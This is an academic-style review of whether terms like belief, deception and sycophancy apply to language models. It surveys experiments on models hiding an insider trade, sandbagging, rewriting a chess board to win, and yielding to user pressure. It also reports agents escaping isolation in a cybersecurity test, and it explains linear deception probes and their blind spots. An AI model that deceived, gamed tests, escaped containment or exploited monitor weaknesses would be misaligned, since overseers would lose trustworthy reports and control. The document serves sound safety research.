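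The proposal assumes that each capacity has one indispensable mechanism, and that researchers can tell when two mechanisms are the same. Craver's comparison of mechanical and quartz watches suggests that whether two mechanisms count as the same may depend on how finely researchers describe them. But by almost any description, a language model's capacities would be analogues of human ones, because its training is very different from a child's development. Analogues still support some inferences. An engineer who has studied how a shark's fin reduces drag can learn something about a dolphin's flipper, but she can't assume that the two have the same skeletal structure.

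### The natural-kind strategy for consciousness

Consciousness is a harder case because researchers don't agree on what mechanism to look for. Doctors usually judge a patient to be conscious if she answers questions or acts deliberately, but a newborn can't answer questions and someone with severe brain damage may be unable to do either. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, suggest that researchers can develop better tests by treating consciousness as a natural kind.

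Their model is the history of hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from signs such as jaundice and fever. By studying which signs and case histories went together, investigators distinguished a form that spread in outbreaks from one with a longer incubation period, which they later linked to blood transfusions. They then found the viruses responsible. Doctors still use the old signs as a rough guide, but a test for the virus can show that a diagnosis based on them is wrong.

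For consciousness, researchers would begin with adults whom nearly everyone accepts as conscious. They would collect many possible markers, including verbal report, deliberate action and kinds of learning that seem to require awareness, and test which ones vary together. If the markers cluster, researchers can look for an underlying property that explains why and use it to judge unclear cases. They might also discover that one of the markers was misleading. Bayne and Shea prefer this to validating new tests by their agreement with old ones, because a test validated only in that way could never correct the old ones. They also don't want to rely on a single theory of consciousness, since none has wide support.

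The strategy can succeed only if there is a natural kind to find. Some philosophers deny that there is, and Bayne and Shea treat the question as open. A marker must also indicate the same thing in each population. An article in The Transmitter discusses a brain response that occurs when a repeated pattern is broken. The response also occurs in newborns, and some theorists take it as a sign that newborns are conscious, but a response that indicates consciousness in adults might not do so in babies.

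In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the natural kind strategy in which researchers revise their tests over repeated rounds. Researchers sympathetic to the strategy have debated whether to work through difficult human cases before turning to animals and machines, or to include animals from the start. Staying close to agreed cases makes each step safer, but it may make the tests depend on features peculiar to humans.

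### Memory in language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. People say it "remembers" a fact in at least three situations, which differ in where the fact is stored.

| Location of the fact | What puts it there | What removes it | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets | Training | Further training may overwrite it | More training, or direct edits to the weights |
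| Context, the text the model is currently processing | A user or the model writes it | The conversation ends | A user writes a correction |
| External store, such as a memory file | Someone or some program saves it | Someone or some program deletes it | An edit to the file |

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a way to distinguish what is stored in an AI system's weights from what is only in its context. The test is to open a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes the old context but leaves the weights unchanged. It must exclude any memory file, because the system would otherwise read the old facts back into the new context.

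A chatbot without a memory file forgets earlier conversations, much as the patient H.M. forgot each day's events, but H.M. still improved at mirror tracing over sessions he couldn't recall. A model that solves a puzzle in ten separate conversations will be no better at it in the eleventh unless its developer has trained it further, because ordinary use leaves its weights unchanged. Extrapolating from H.M. to the chatbot would therefore give the wrong prediction about practice. The word "memory" is also a poor guide from one kind of machine memory to another. A user who corrects a model's mistake about a historical date can expect the correction to last for that conversation, but not to carry over to other users' conversations.

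### Definitions of deception and the belief condition

A man who gives a tourist wrong directions by mistake has misled her but not deceived her. On the usual understanding, a deceiver must represent the truth himself while causing someone else to believe something false. Purely behavioural definitions drop the requirement that the deceiver represent the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) discusses an example from Park and colleagues, who define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, and they apply it to both bluffing in games and sycophancy.

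Shkolnikov objects by imagining a system that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on insider information and the other whether it admits this to the user. On average, it trades and conceals this one time in four. An observer who saw only the result would call this deception, although the second coin has no connection with the trade or with what the user believes. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. The objective can come from outside the system, for example from the user's instructions.

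A behavioural definition is good enough to estimate some kinds of harm, since a customer loses the same money whether a false statement was a lie or an accident. It is much less useful for predicting what would prevent the next false statement. A liar may stop if he learns that his victim already knows the truth, but the victim's knowledge would not affect statements chosen by coin toss.

### Lessons from research on ape language

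People easily see intentions in behaviour that has a simpler cause. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language with the study of AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. We can't judge whether she had created a new phrase without knowing how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

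Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right ones. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans had similarly seemed to do arithmetic by responding to his trainer's breathing. Nim may also have learned to keep making signs for things he wanted until someone gave him one. His best-known long "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs in which he repeatedly asked for an orange.

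Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theories. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions. It did, but it could equally have been following instructions. In another experiment, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. However, Summerfield and colleagues accept that one model in the chess study was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74% of its games.

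Summerfield and colleagues suggest a useful control for experiments in which a model wavers between completing its task and obeying an order to shut down. Researchers could give the model similarly contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, there would be little reason to attribute the original result to a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues think the possibility that AI systems can scheme is serious enough to need better experiments.

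### A guessing game and a stock trade

Shkolnikov ran this more controlled kind of experiment on two mid-sized models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The work is a single-author preprint, so it needs replication, particularly on larger models. But one of its main points follows from how language models work. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software then picks one, often with some randomness. A model may therefore give a false answer because of the random pick, even if it assigned the true answer a higher probability.

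In a guessing game, Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE", then asked which option they had chosen. The text up to "DONE" was identical in every run, so a model's internal state at that point was identical too. It could not have held a secret 3 in one run and a secret 7 in another. It had not settled on the same option every time either, because its later answers ranged over all ten. Different answers across runs therefore don't show that the model made a secret choice each time, or that it was lying about the choice.

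When Shkolnikov instead put a particular secret choice into the prompt, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could evidently keep track of a choice once there was one. Luo and colleagues had interpreted changing answers in a similar game as a drifting belief, but Shkolnikov's result suggests that the models may not have made a choice in the first place. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift almost disappeared when the prompt contained the secret choice.

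A further experiment adapted a well-known scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader, uses an insider tip and hides this from its manager. Shkolnikov's models read that they had already received a tip and traded on it. The manager, Amy, then asked whether they had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured their tendency to conceal it as

P(conceal) / [P(conceal) + P(admit)],

where each P is the probability of that answer before any random pick. If a model gives concealment a probability of 0.2 and admission 0.6, the result is 0.25.

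The tendency to conceal was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the prompt said that Amy did not already know about the tip. This is some evidence for deception, since there is no point in hiding a fact from someone who knows it. The coin-tossing system would not show such a difference. But the effect varied with the wording. In Gemma it was 59 points when "yes" meant admitting the tip and 8 when "no" did, and in Qwen it was 25 and 1. The sentence telling the models that Amy knew also restated the true answer, which might by itself have made them more likely to give it. A follow-up experiment on the wording was inconclusive.

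Other results fit less well with the idea that the models deceive for profit. Telling them to maximise returns increased concealment by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. A trader who cared only about returns would have concealed less. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered which answer would cost them money.

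The models were also much more likely to conceal the tip if the prompt described how to do it. Adding that description to a prompt that gave only a goal and a motive raised the tendency by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Someone who found concealment in the full scenario might therefore overestimate how often it would occur in models that had a similar motive but weren't told how to act on it.

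### Predicting behaviour from an inferred belief

The belief condition would be easier to apply if researchers could measure a model's beliefs without relying on any single answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether one number can summarise what a model believes about a yes-or-no question. If it can, researchers should be able to infer the number from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

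They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying a hidden opponent in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For a decision between acting and not acting, they assumed that

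logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z),

where z is the inferred degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to that prompt, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely.

Suppose a model becomes more likely than not to act once z exceeds one third. If β is 4, it will act 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. If β is 1, the figures are 67% and 33%, so the model's belief predicts its actions much less well. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to acting at a sharp threshold.

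For the most capable models, predictions were accurate in all three areas. They ranked a model's responses to two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many predictions also held for an area or phrasing of the decision that the researchers had not used to fit the equation. Less capable models were less consistent. They often needed a higher degree of belief before acting if the prompt presented the decision as a bet, even when the odds made it equivalent to the other versions.

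"Belief" is therefore projectible in capable models for this range of decisions. A single stated probability was often enough to predict the decisions, and in the best models it accounted for over 90% of the predictive success. However, the beliefs belonged only partly to the model as a whole. In a separate test of two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which passage of reasoning the model happened to generate beforehand.

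These results make the belief condition for deception easier to apply, but they don't show that it is ever met. The prompts gave the models no particular reason to mislead anyone, and each required a single response about one uncertain fact. Models might answer much less consistently if they had such a reason. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

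### Extrapolation from published text

A model may also answer like a person because it has learned from text how people answer. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. Its score started low, rose after it read accounts of traumatic events such as a car accident, and partly fell back after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the model's training text included descriptions of how people respond to trauma and relaxation. It could have extended those patterns without having any state that resembled anxiety.

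They tested this explanation by asking three language models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. These models had probably learned from much of the same published writing, but none was predicting its own behaviour. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for every text. The original experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from extrapolation. It doesn't rule out such a state either, since a model that had one might give the same answers.

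In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, the way people learned to fear a face affected when they later showed that fear. Some participants received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All of them later showed a fear response when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, those who had only heard about the shock showed no response. Responses that look the same on one measure can therefore differ on another, even within a single species.

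Rats and other animals used to study depression can't have learned their behavior from text, as a language model might. A rat that has received inescapable shocks may later fail to escape shocks that it could. This passivity resembles depression, but the resemblance didn't reveal the mechanism behind it. For decades, psychologists thought that such animals had learned that their actions made no difference. Another possibility was that passivity is the natural response to prolonged shock and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Amat and colleagues tested these explanations by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were able to stop the shocks. The next day, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

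Schulz and Scheuber recommend similar tests for machines, starting from states caused by the results of a machine's own actions rather than by a description in its prompt. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. No study of a machine trained on text included a test that could rule out extrapolation. That explanation did not apply to nine of the induced states, because the machines had never trained on text or had received the same input in every condition. Language models coded the studies, though two models from different developers agreed on how to classify 41 of them.

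### The defence of mental terms

Defenders of using mental terms for machines can accept that a model learned its responses from text but deny that this shows what produces them now. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system trained to predict words only predicts words. Training may produce internal states that represent what the words are about, because such states help the system predict words.

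Their main example is a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change one square, the model's next move was usually legal on the altered board. The model had never been shown a board, but it had learned something about the board and used it to choose moves. Later work suggests that it relied on many local rules rather than one consistent method, so its understanding is still well short of the broad understanding a human player may have.

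Other defenders think the inner workings matter less. On an *interpretationist* view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder's results support this view for a narrow set of decisions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more boldly that if a chatbot really answers questions, as people ordinarily say it does, it must also have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. A critic can reply that ordinary speech is weak evidence here, since people also talked freely about what Washoe meant.

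David Chalmers more cautiously proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which would play some of the roles of human beliefs and desires without sharing all their features. This fits the evidence better than fully accepting the human terms or banning them, because researchers can say which features they have tested. Critics of current methods, such as Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, detectable by the same method across topics, and used by the model when it responds. They argue that existing measurements fall short.

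Defenders also have a good reply to the complaint that the goals in these experiments came from a prompt. An employee who hides a leak on his manager's orders still deceives the customer. Shkolnikov's own definition allows for this, and he mentions where the goal came from mainly to dispute whether a model has agency of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov takes the incident as strong evidence about the agents' abilities and the risk of losing control, but not as evidence of malice, since the prompt supplied the goal and other software kept the agents working on it. An investigator might still predict their next step best by treating them as pursuing that goal, but she would have much less reason than with a human burglar to expect guilt or fear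 of punishment to slow them down.

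## Reviews, expert surveys and benchmark scores on what counts as sycophancy

"Sycophancy" is another word for human conduct that researchers now apply to machines. Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who praises powerful people insincerely to gain something. Most AI researchers have dropped the insincerity and the motive, which they can rarely observe, and use the word for a pattern in what a model writes, though they disagree about which pattern.

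### From false claims to flattery and framing

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues trace how the term widened. In early experiments, researchers tested whether a model adjusted its answers to a view the user had stated. In 2023, for example, Perez and colleagues had a language model write prompts in which users described their politics, and found that models tended to give matching answers. Sharma and colleagues then distinguished three forms: changing a correct answer when the user objects, praising a poem more if the user says they like it, and repeating a mistake the user made.

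Researchers can identify a wrongly changed answer only when the question has a correct one, and many users' questions, such as whether to forgive a brother, do not. Atwell and colleagues (2025) instead compare how far a model changes its estimate with how far the evidence justifies changing it. Suppose a model puts the chance that a bill will pass at 40%, and a user shows it a poll that should raise this to 50%. If the model moves to 70% because the user also says she is sure the bill will pass, the extra 20 points count as sycophancy. The difficulty is working out how far the poll alone should have moved the estimate.

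Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, widened the term further by borrowing the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. They define sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. Their benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, covers four forms of it:

- validating the user's feelings or perspective
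- hedging instead of giving clear advice
- accepting the user's framing of a problem
- taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is

In one of their examples, a man asks whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. He hasn't stated a false belief, so the early tests would not apply to him. But if a model replies that he only wanted to understand the relationship, it has protected his self-image.

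Companies and lawmakers have widened the term too. According to Ye and colleagues, the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 treated sycophancy mainly as changing a stance to please the user. Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and called it "overly flattering or agreeable". A Californian bill, SB 1119, counts a chatbot's conduct as excessively sycophantic if it is likely to impair the user's autonomy or decisions. The bill doesn't list specific behaviours, so anyone enforcing it would first have to find out which ones have that effect.

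### Seventy papers in eight cells

Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 by two distinctions. A model can defer to the user's *position*, such as a factual claim or an opinion, or to the user as a *person* with abilities and feelings. Either kind of deference can be explicit, or implicit through omission, framing or tone. The table shows how many papers cover each combination. Many papers cover more than one, and two fit none.

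| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Most of what researchers know about "sycophancy" therefore concerns models that openly endorse a user's factual mistake or opinion. The single paper on implicit deference to a user's abilities, by Du and colleagues, proposes a classification and doesn't test any model. The exact proportions matter less, because Ye and colleagues looked for papers covering every type of behaviour and did not try to collect every relevant paper.

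Even tests in the same cell can count different things. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions with 1.2 million trials, measures sycophancy in two ways. In its shorter trials, the user's question already contains a false claim, and the researchers count wrong answers that match the claim. In its longer trials, the model answers before the user makes the claim, and the researchers count how often it abandons its first answer, using only trials where that answer was correct. A model that already shared the user's misconception would look sycophantic in the shorter trials without deferring to anyone, while the longer trials would exclude that question.

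### What 106 experts call sycophantic

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had written at least one paper on sycophancy or a closely related topic. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. Earlier in the survey, the researchers had rated 24 short descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives the average ratings for some of these descriptions.

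| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Changes from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback | 2.13 |
| Selects information that supports the user's opinion | 1.75 |
| Gives the user unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| Affirms the user's feelings whether or not this is appropriate | 1.40 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Uses language that conveys deference | 0.21 |
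| Changes from an incorrect to a correct position after pushback | −0.14 |
| Mirrors the user's style of communication | −0.27 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that experts recognise deference to a position whether it is explicit or implicit, with average ratings of 1.13 and 1.20, but recognise deference to a person mainly when it is explicit (1.15 against 0.14). The wording of the descriptions suggests that the experts may instead have been responding to excess. Praise that is "unwarranted" is excessive by definition, while language that conveys deference might be ordinary politeness. The experts also gave only −0.16 to a model that "expresses excitement in engaging with the user", which is explicit but not obviously a fault.

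### Two reliability figures from one survey

The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, and the reliability of the average over all 106 experts was 0.960. The two figures can both be right because they answer different questions. For a single expert,

reliability = variance between behaviours / (variance between behaviours + variance between experts)

The first variance is how much the behaviours' average ratings differ, and the second is how much experts differ when they rate the same behaviour. Ye and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations imply variances of about 0.54 and 2.41, which give a reliability of 0.18. Averaging over 106 experts divides the second variance by 106, reducing it to 0.023 and raising the reliability to 0.96.

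One expert's rating typically differs from the group's average by about 1.5 points on a scale that spans six points. The error in the average is about 0.15 points. Another panel of 106 similar experts would therefore put the 24 behaviours in nearly the same order, but any one expert's ratings would be hard to predict. If a company hires one expert to label its chatbot's replies, the labels will depend a good deal on whom it hires. The average of ten experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69.

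The figure of 0.184 probably understates how much the experts agreed. Before calculating it, Ye and colleagues reversed the scores for nine descriptions of non-sycophantic conduct, such as correcting the user's errors. Suppose every expert had given −3 to correcting errors and 3 to abandoning a correct answer. They would have agreed perfectly, but the reversal would have made both scores 3 and removed the variance between the two behaviours. Without the reversal, the published averages imply a single-expert reliability of about 0.33, which is still low.

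Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from confusion about the scale. Ratings for correcting the user's errors had a standard deviation of 2.1. If every expert had chosen a number from −3 to 0, the standard deviation could not have been much above 1.5, so some experts must have rated correcting errors as sycophantic. They probably did not mean this, and five participants said afterwards that they had been unsure what the negative end of the scale meant.

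Even perfect agreement among the experts would not have shown that sycophancy is a natural kind. Jewellers could agree about which stones to call jade while the word covered two minerals. The experts judged whether a word fits a description, not whether a model that shows one of these behaviours tends to show the others. A factor analysis of their ratings has the same limit, because it describes how researchers use the word. The one-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.60 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95, which suggests that experts who apply the word generously to one behaviour do not always do so for others.

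Disagreement about what counts as sycophancy is also weak evidence against a natural kind. People can argue over whether a tomato is a vegetable without disputing anything about how it grows. A survey would give more direct evidence if it asked experts to predict which behaviours occur together in models, because researchers could then test the predictions. This survey does establish that a reader who learns only that a new model is "less sycophantic" can't tell which behaviours have changed.

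### Gemini in SycEval and ELEPHANT

To support their case, Ye and colleagues write that two benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT, rank the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. Cheng and colleagues also describe their ELEPHANT results as the reverse of SycEval's.

The two studies tested slightly different models. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter model than Pro, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and eight others. A reversal in the rankings is also weak evidence because SycEval covered only three models. If someone ranked three models twice at random, the top model in one ranking would come last in the other a third of the time.

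The gaps between models in SycEval are also small. Gemini had the highest rate of sycophancy, 62.47%, and ChatGPT the lowest, 56.71%. SycEval found nearly as large a difference depending on when the user's objection appeared. The rate was 61.75% when it came before the question and 56.52% when it came after the model's first answer.

A more serious problem is what these rates include. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a re-implementation of SycEval's procedure. If the tested model's first answer is correct, another language model writes an objection that argues for a wrong answer. If the first answer is wrong, the objection argues for the right one. The supporting evidence is invented either way. Fanous and colleagues call a change that leads to a correct answer *progressive* sycophancy and a change that leads to an incorrect answer *regressive* sycophancy. (Ye and colleagues'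 main text wrongly describes the progressive form as agreeing with an incorrect objection, although their appendix has it right.)

SycEval found progressive changes, which corrected a mistake, in 43.52% of cases and regressive changes, which introduced one, in 14.66%. About three quarters of the changes it counts as sycophantic were therefore corrections. The experts in Ye and colleagues' survey rated corrections of this kind as close to neutral.

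One reason to count changes from a wrong answer to a right one is that a model that accepts invented evidence for a true claim might also accept it for a false one. But the model might instead recognise the right answer once somebody mentions it, and a combined rate can't separate the two. The combined rate also depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. Suppose two models each change their answer under pressure 80% of the time when it was wrong and 20% of the time when it was right. If half of the first model's answers start out wrong, its overall rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. If 60% of the second model's answers start out wrong, its rate is 56%. That gap is as large as the one between Gemini and ChatGPT, even though the two hypothetical models respond to pressure identically.

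ELEPHANT's scores have a different basis. For each prompt p in a set P, a language model labels a reply 1 if it shows a given form of sycophancy and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average difference between the tested model's label and the label for a human reply:

S = (1/|P|) × Σ [s_model(p) − s_human(p)]

On general requests for advice, for instance, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, so the average score was 0.50. Cheng and colleagues also took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had each one rewritten from the other party's point of view. On average, models told both parties they were not at fault 48% of the time. An unusual moral outlook would not easily explain this, because a model that applied one consistently would normally side with only one of them.

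Gemini scored lowest or tied for lowest in seven of ELEPHANT's 11 comparisons. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, it validated the poster about as often as people did. But on general requests for advice, its validation score was 0.52, slightly above average. Alibaba's Qwen model had the lowest validation score on those requests, 0.29, but the second highest on the Reddit posts, 0.71. GPT-5 hedged with both parties to a conflict in only 14% of cases but accepted both parties' framing in 81%. These results are better evidence than the comparison with SycEval that sycophancy is not one uniform tendency, because every score comes from the same 11 models and the same research team.

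### Sympathy and giving way

In one ELEPHANT prompt, a woman with a baby says she wants to be more confident when making friends. A person suggested that she join a mothers' group. A model began by telling her that her feelings were normal, which ELEPHANT counts as validation sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues accept that validation may help in a case like hers, but it still raises the model's sycophancy score.

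Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that such scoring encourages developers to make models cold. In their example, a user believes that the earth is flat and his friends have just humiliated him for saying so. A good reply would tell him that the earth is round and acknowledge that the experience was painful. They therefore score sycophancy and appropriate sympathy separately. Their sycophancy rules, unlike SycEval's, also distinguish insistence from evidence. A model fails if it abandons a well-supported position because the user insists, or if it refuses to change its position when the user produces good evidence.

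The researchers tested eight models in conversations with five messages from a simulated user. The models tended either to give way under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, to become dismissive. These conversations were harder than ordinary ones because the researchers drafted two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. Even so, the results suggest that a developer could lower a model's score on ELEPHANT by removing sympathy from its replies, and learn little about whether it would still agree that the earth is flat.

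### Scores on neighbouring tests

Comparing different benchmarks is difficult because their models, prompts and graders all differ. Syco-bench avoids much of this by giving the same models four tests:

- whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument
- how far its position follows the user's
- whether it prefers an idea that it believes is the user's
- whether it plays along with delusional statements

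The models differed substantially on each test, but scores on different tests were generally only weakly related. In psychometric terms, the tests lack convergent validity. The benchmark paper suggests that each test may capture a separate aspect of sycophancy, or that some tests may not fit the paper's concept of it. A third possibility is that the tests are noisy, like many of the laboratory tasks psychologists use to measure self-control.

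In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compared two tests that are much more alike. They gave 13 AI assistants 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, on subjects ranging from abortion law to evolution. A language model played a user who agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. In the direct test, this user spent five turns pressing the assistant for its opinion. In the debate test, the user only argued and never asked for an opinion. Nogueira and colleagues called an assistant sycophantic on a topic if it ended up supporting the claim when the user agreed with it and rejecting the claim when the user disagreed.

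The median rate of sycophancy was 50.0% in the direct test and 78.9% in the debate test. That is 1.6 times as high, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as two to three times. The change varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 21.1%, the second lowest in the direct test, to 86.8%, which only four of the 13 assistants exceeded in the debate test. The rate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fell from 31.6% to 23.7%.

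Across the 13 assistants, the published rates on the two tests correlate at about 0.69. Without Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate on both, the correlation falls to about 0.52. The direct test therefore gives a moderate indication of which assistants will give way in a debate, but a poor estimate of how often. The correlation is only moderate even though both tests used the same topics, simulated user and grader, so there is little reason to expect either test to predict something as different as overpraising a poem.

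It is also debatable whether the second test measures sycophancy. A user who argues for a wealth tax for five turns gives the assistant reasons as well as pressure, and it is hard to say how much those reasons should change its answer. Sycophancy is easier to identify on scientific topics, where some assistants defended vaccines or evolution when asked directly but gave way when a user argued against them.

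### Rates in deployed systems

Researchers choose the prompts in benchmarks, so benchmark rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, examined real conversations from March and April 2026. Automated tools searched a random sample of one million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each of these contained sycophantic behaviour.

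It found some in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was also 18% in conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and 9% in those without pushback. (These numbers don't quite fit together. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in an average of 15% in other areas, which would make the overall rate about 10%. Anthropic may have calculated some of the averages differently.)

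Anthropic thinks pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. More frequent pushback in conversations about relationships, where Claude is more sycophantic anyway, can explain very little of the gap in sycophancy rates between conversations with and without pushback. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so if pushback itself had no effect, this difference in topics would produce rates of about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without.

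The grader's definition of sycophancy may explain more. The grader considered whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude can only back down if someone challenges it, so conversations with pushback have an extra way to be counted as sycophantic. This could account for part of the doubling even if Claude flattered both groups of users equally. Anthropic could check by comparing only how often Claude overpraised users in each group.

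The overall rate of 9% also depends on what people asked about. If conversations about relationships have a rate of 25%, the rest must average about 7%. A counselling service where 60% of conversations were about relationships could expect a rate of about 18% from Claude, even if its rate on each topic stayed the same.

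## Detector transfer between forms of deception and sycophancy

Two benchmarks can disagree about sycophancy because they count different things in a model's replies. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the model's internal states. If lying to please a user and lying to hide a mistake depend on the same internal state, a detector built for one should also detect the other. This would help engineers, who can't collect examples of every deception a future model might attempt.

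### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations*. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

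score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. To train a probe, a researcher labels some responses as deceptive and others as honest, and a program finds weights that give the deceptive ones higher scores. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, and training produces weights of 2, −1 and 0, with b = 0. A response with activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Another with activations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the probe rates the first as more likely to be deceptive. Researchers call a set of weights like this a *direction*, because it defines one line through the space of possible activations.

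Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive response scores higher in eight of the nine deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round.

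AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so an engineer can't use a high AUROC alone to choose an alarm threshold. A probe might score honest news summaries near 0.2 and false ones near 0.5, which gives a perfect AUROC on news. If it scores harmless short stories near 0.7, a threshold of 0.4 will set off the alarm for every story.

Running a probe on a form of deception it was not trained on tests projectibility fairly directly. The category is deception, and the projected property is a high score on a particular weighted sum. The test is whether this property, observed in lies of one form, also holds for lies of another.

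### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported encouraging results from such a test in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their method. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They supply the same reply in both cases, such as the start of a sentence about the blue whale, and train the probe to detect which instruction preceded it. Natarajan and colleagues ignore the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe can't depend on whether the sentence turns out to be true.

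Goldowsky-Dill's team tested their probe on situations very different from its training examples. In some, the model could hide an insider trade from its manager, and in others it could deliberately underperform on a test. The AUROC was above 0.96, which is good evidence of transfer, but the probe sometimes also gave high scores for deception to completely honest responses. In follow-up work, Parrack and colleagues found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

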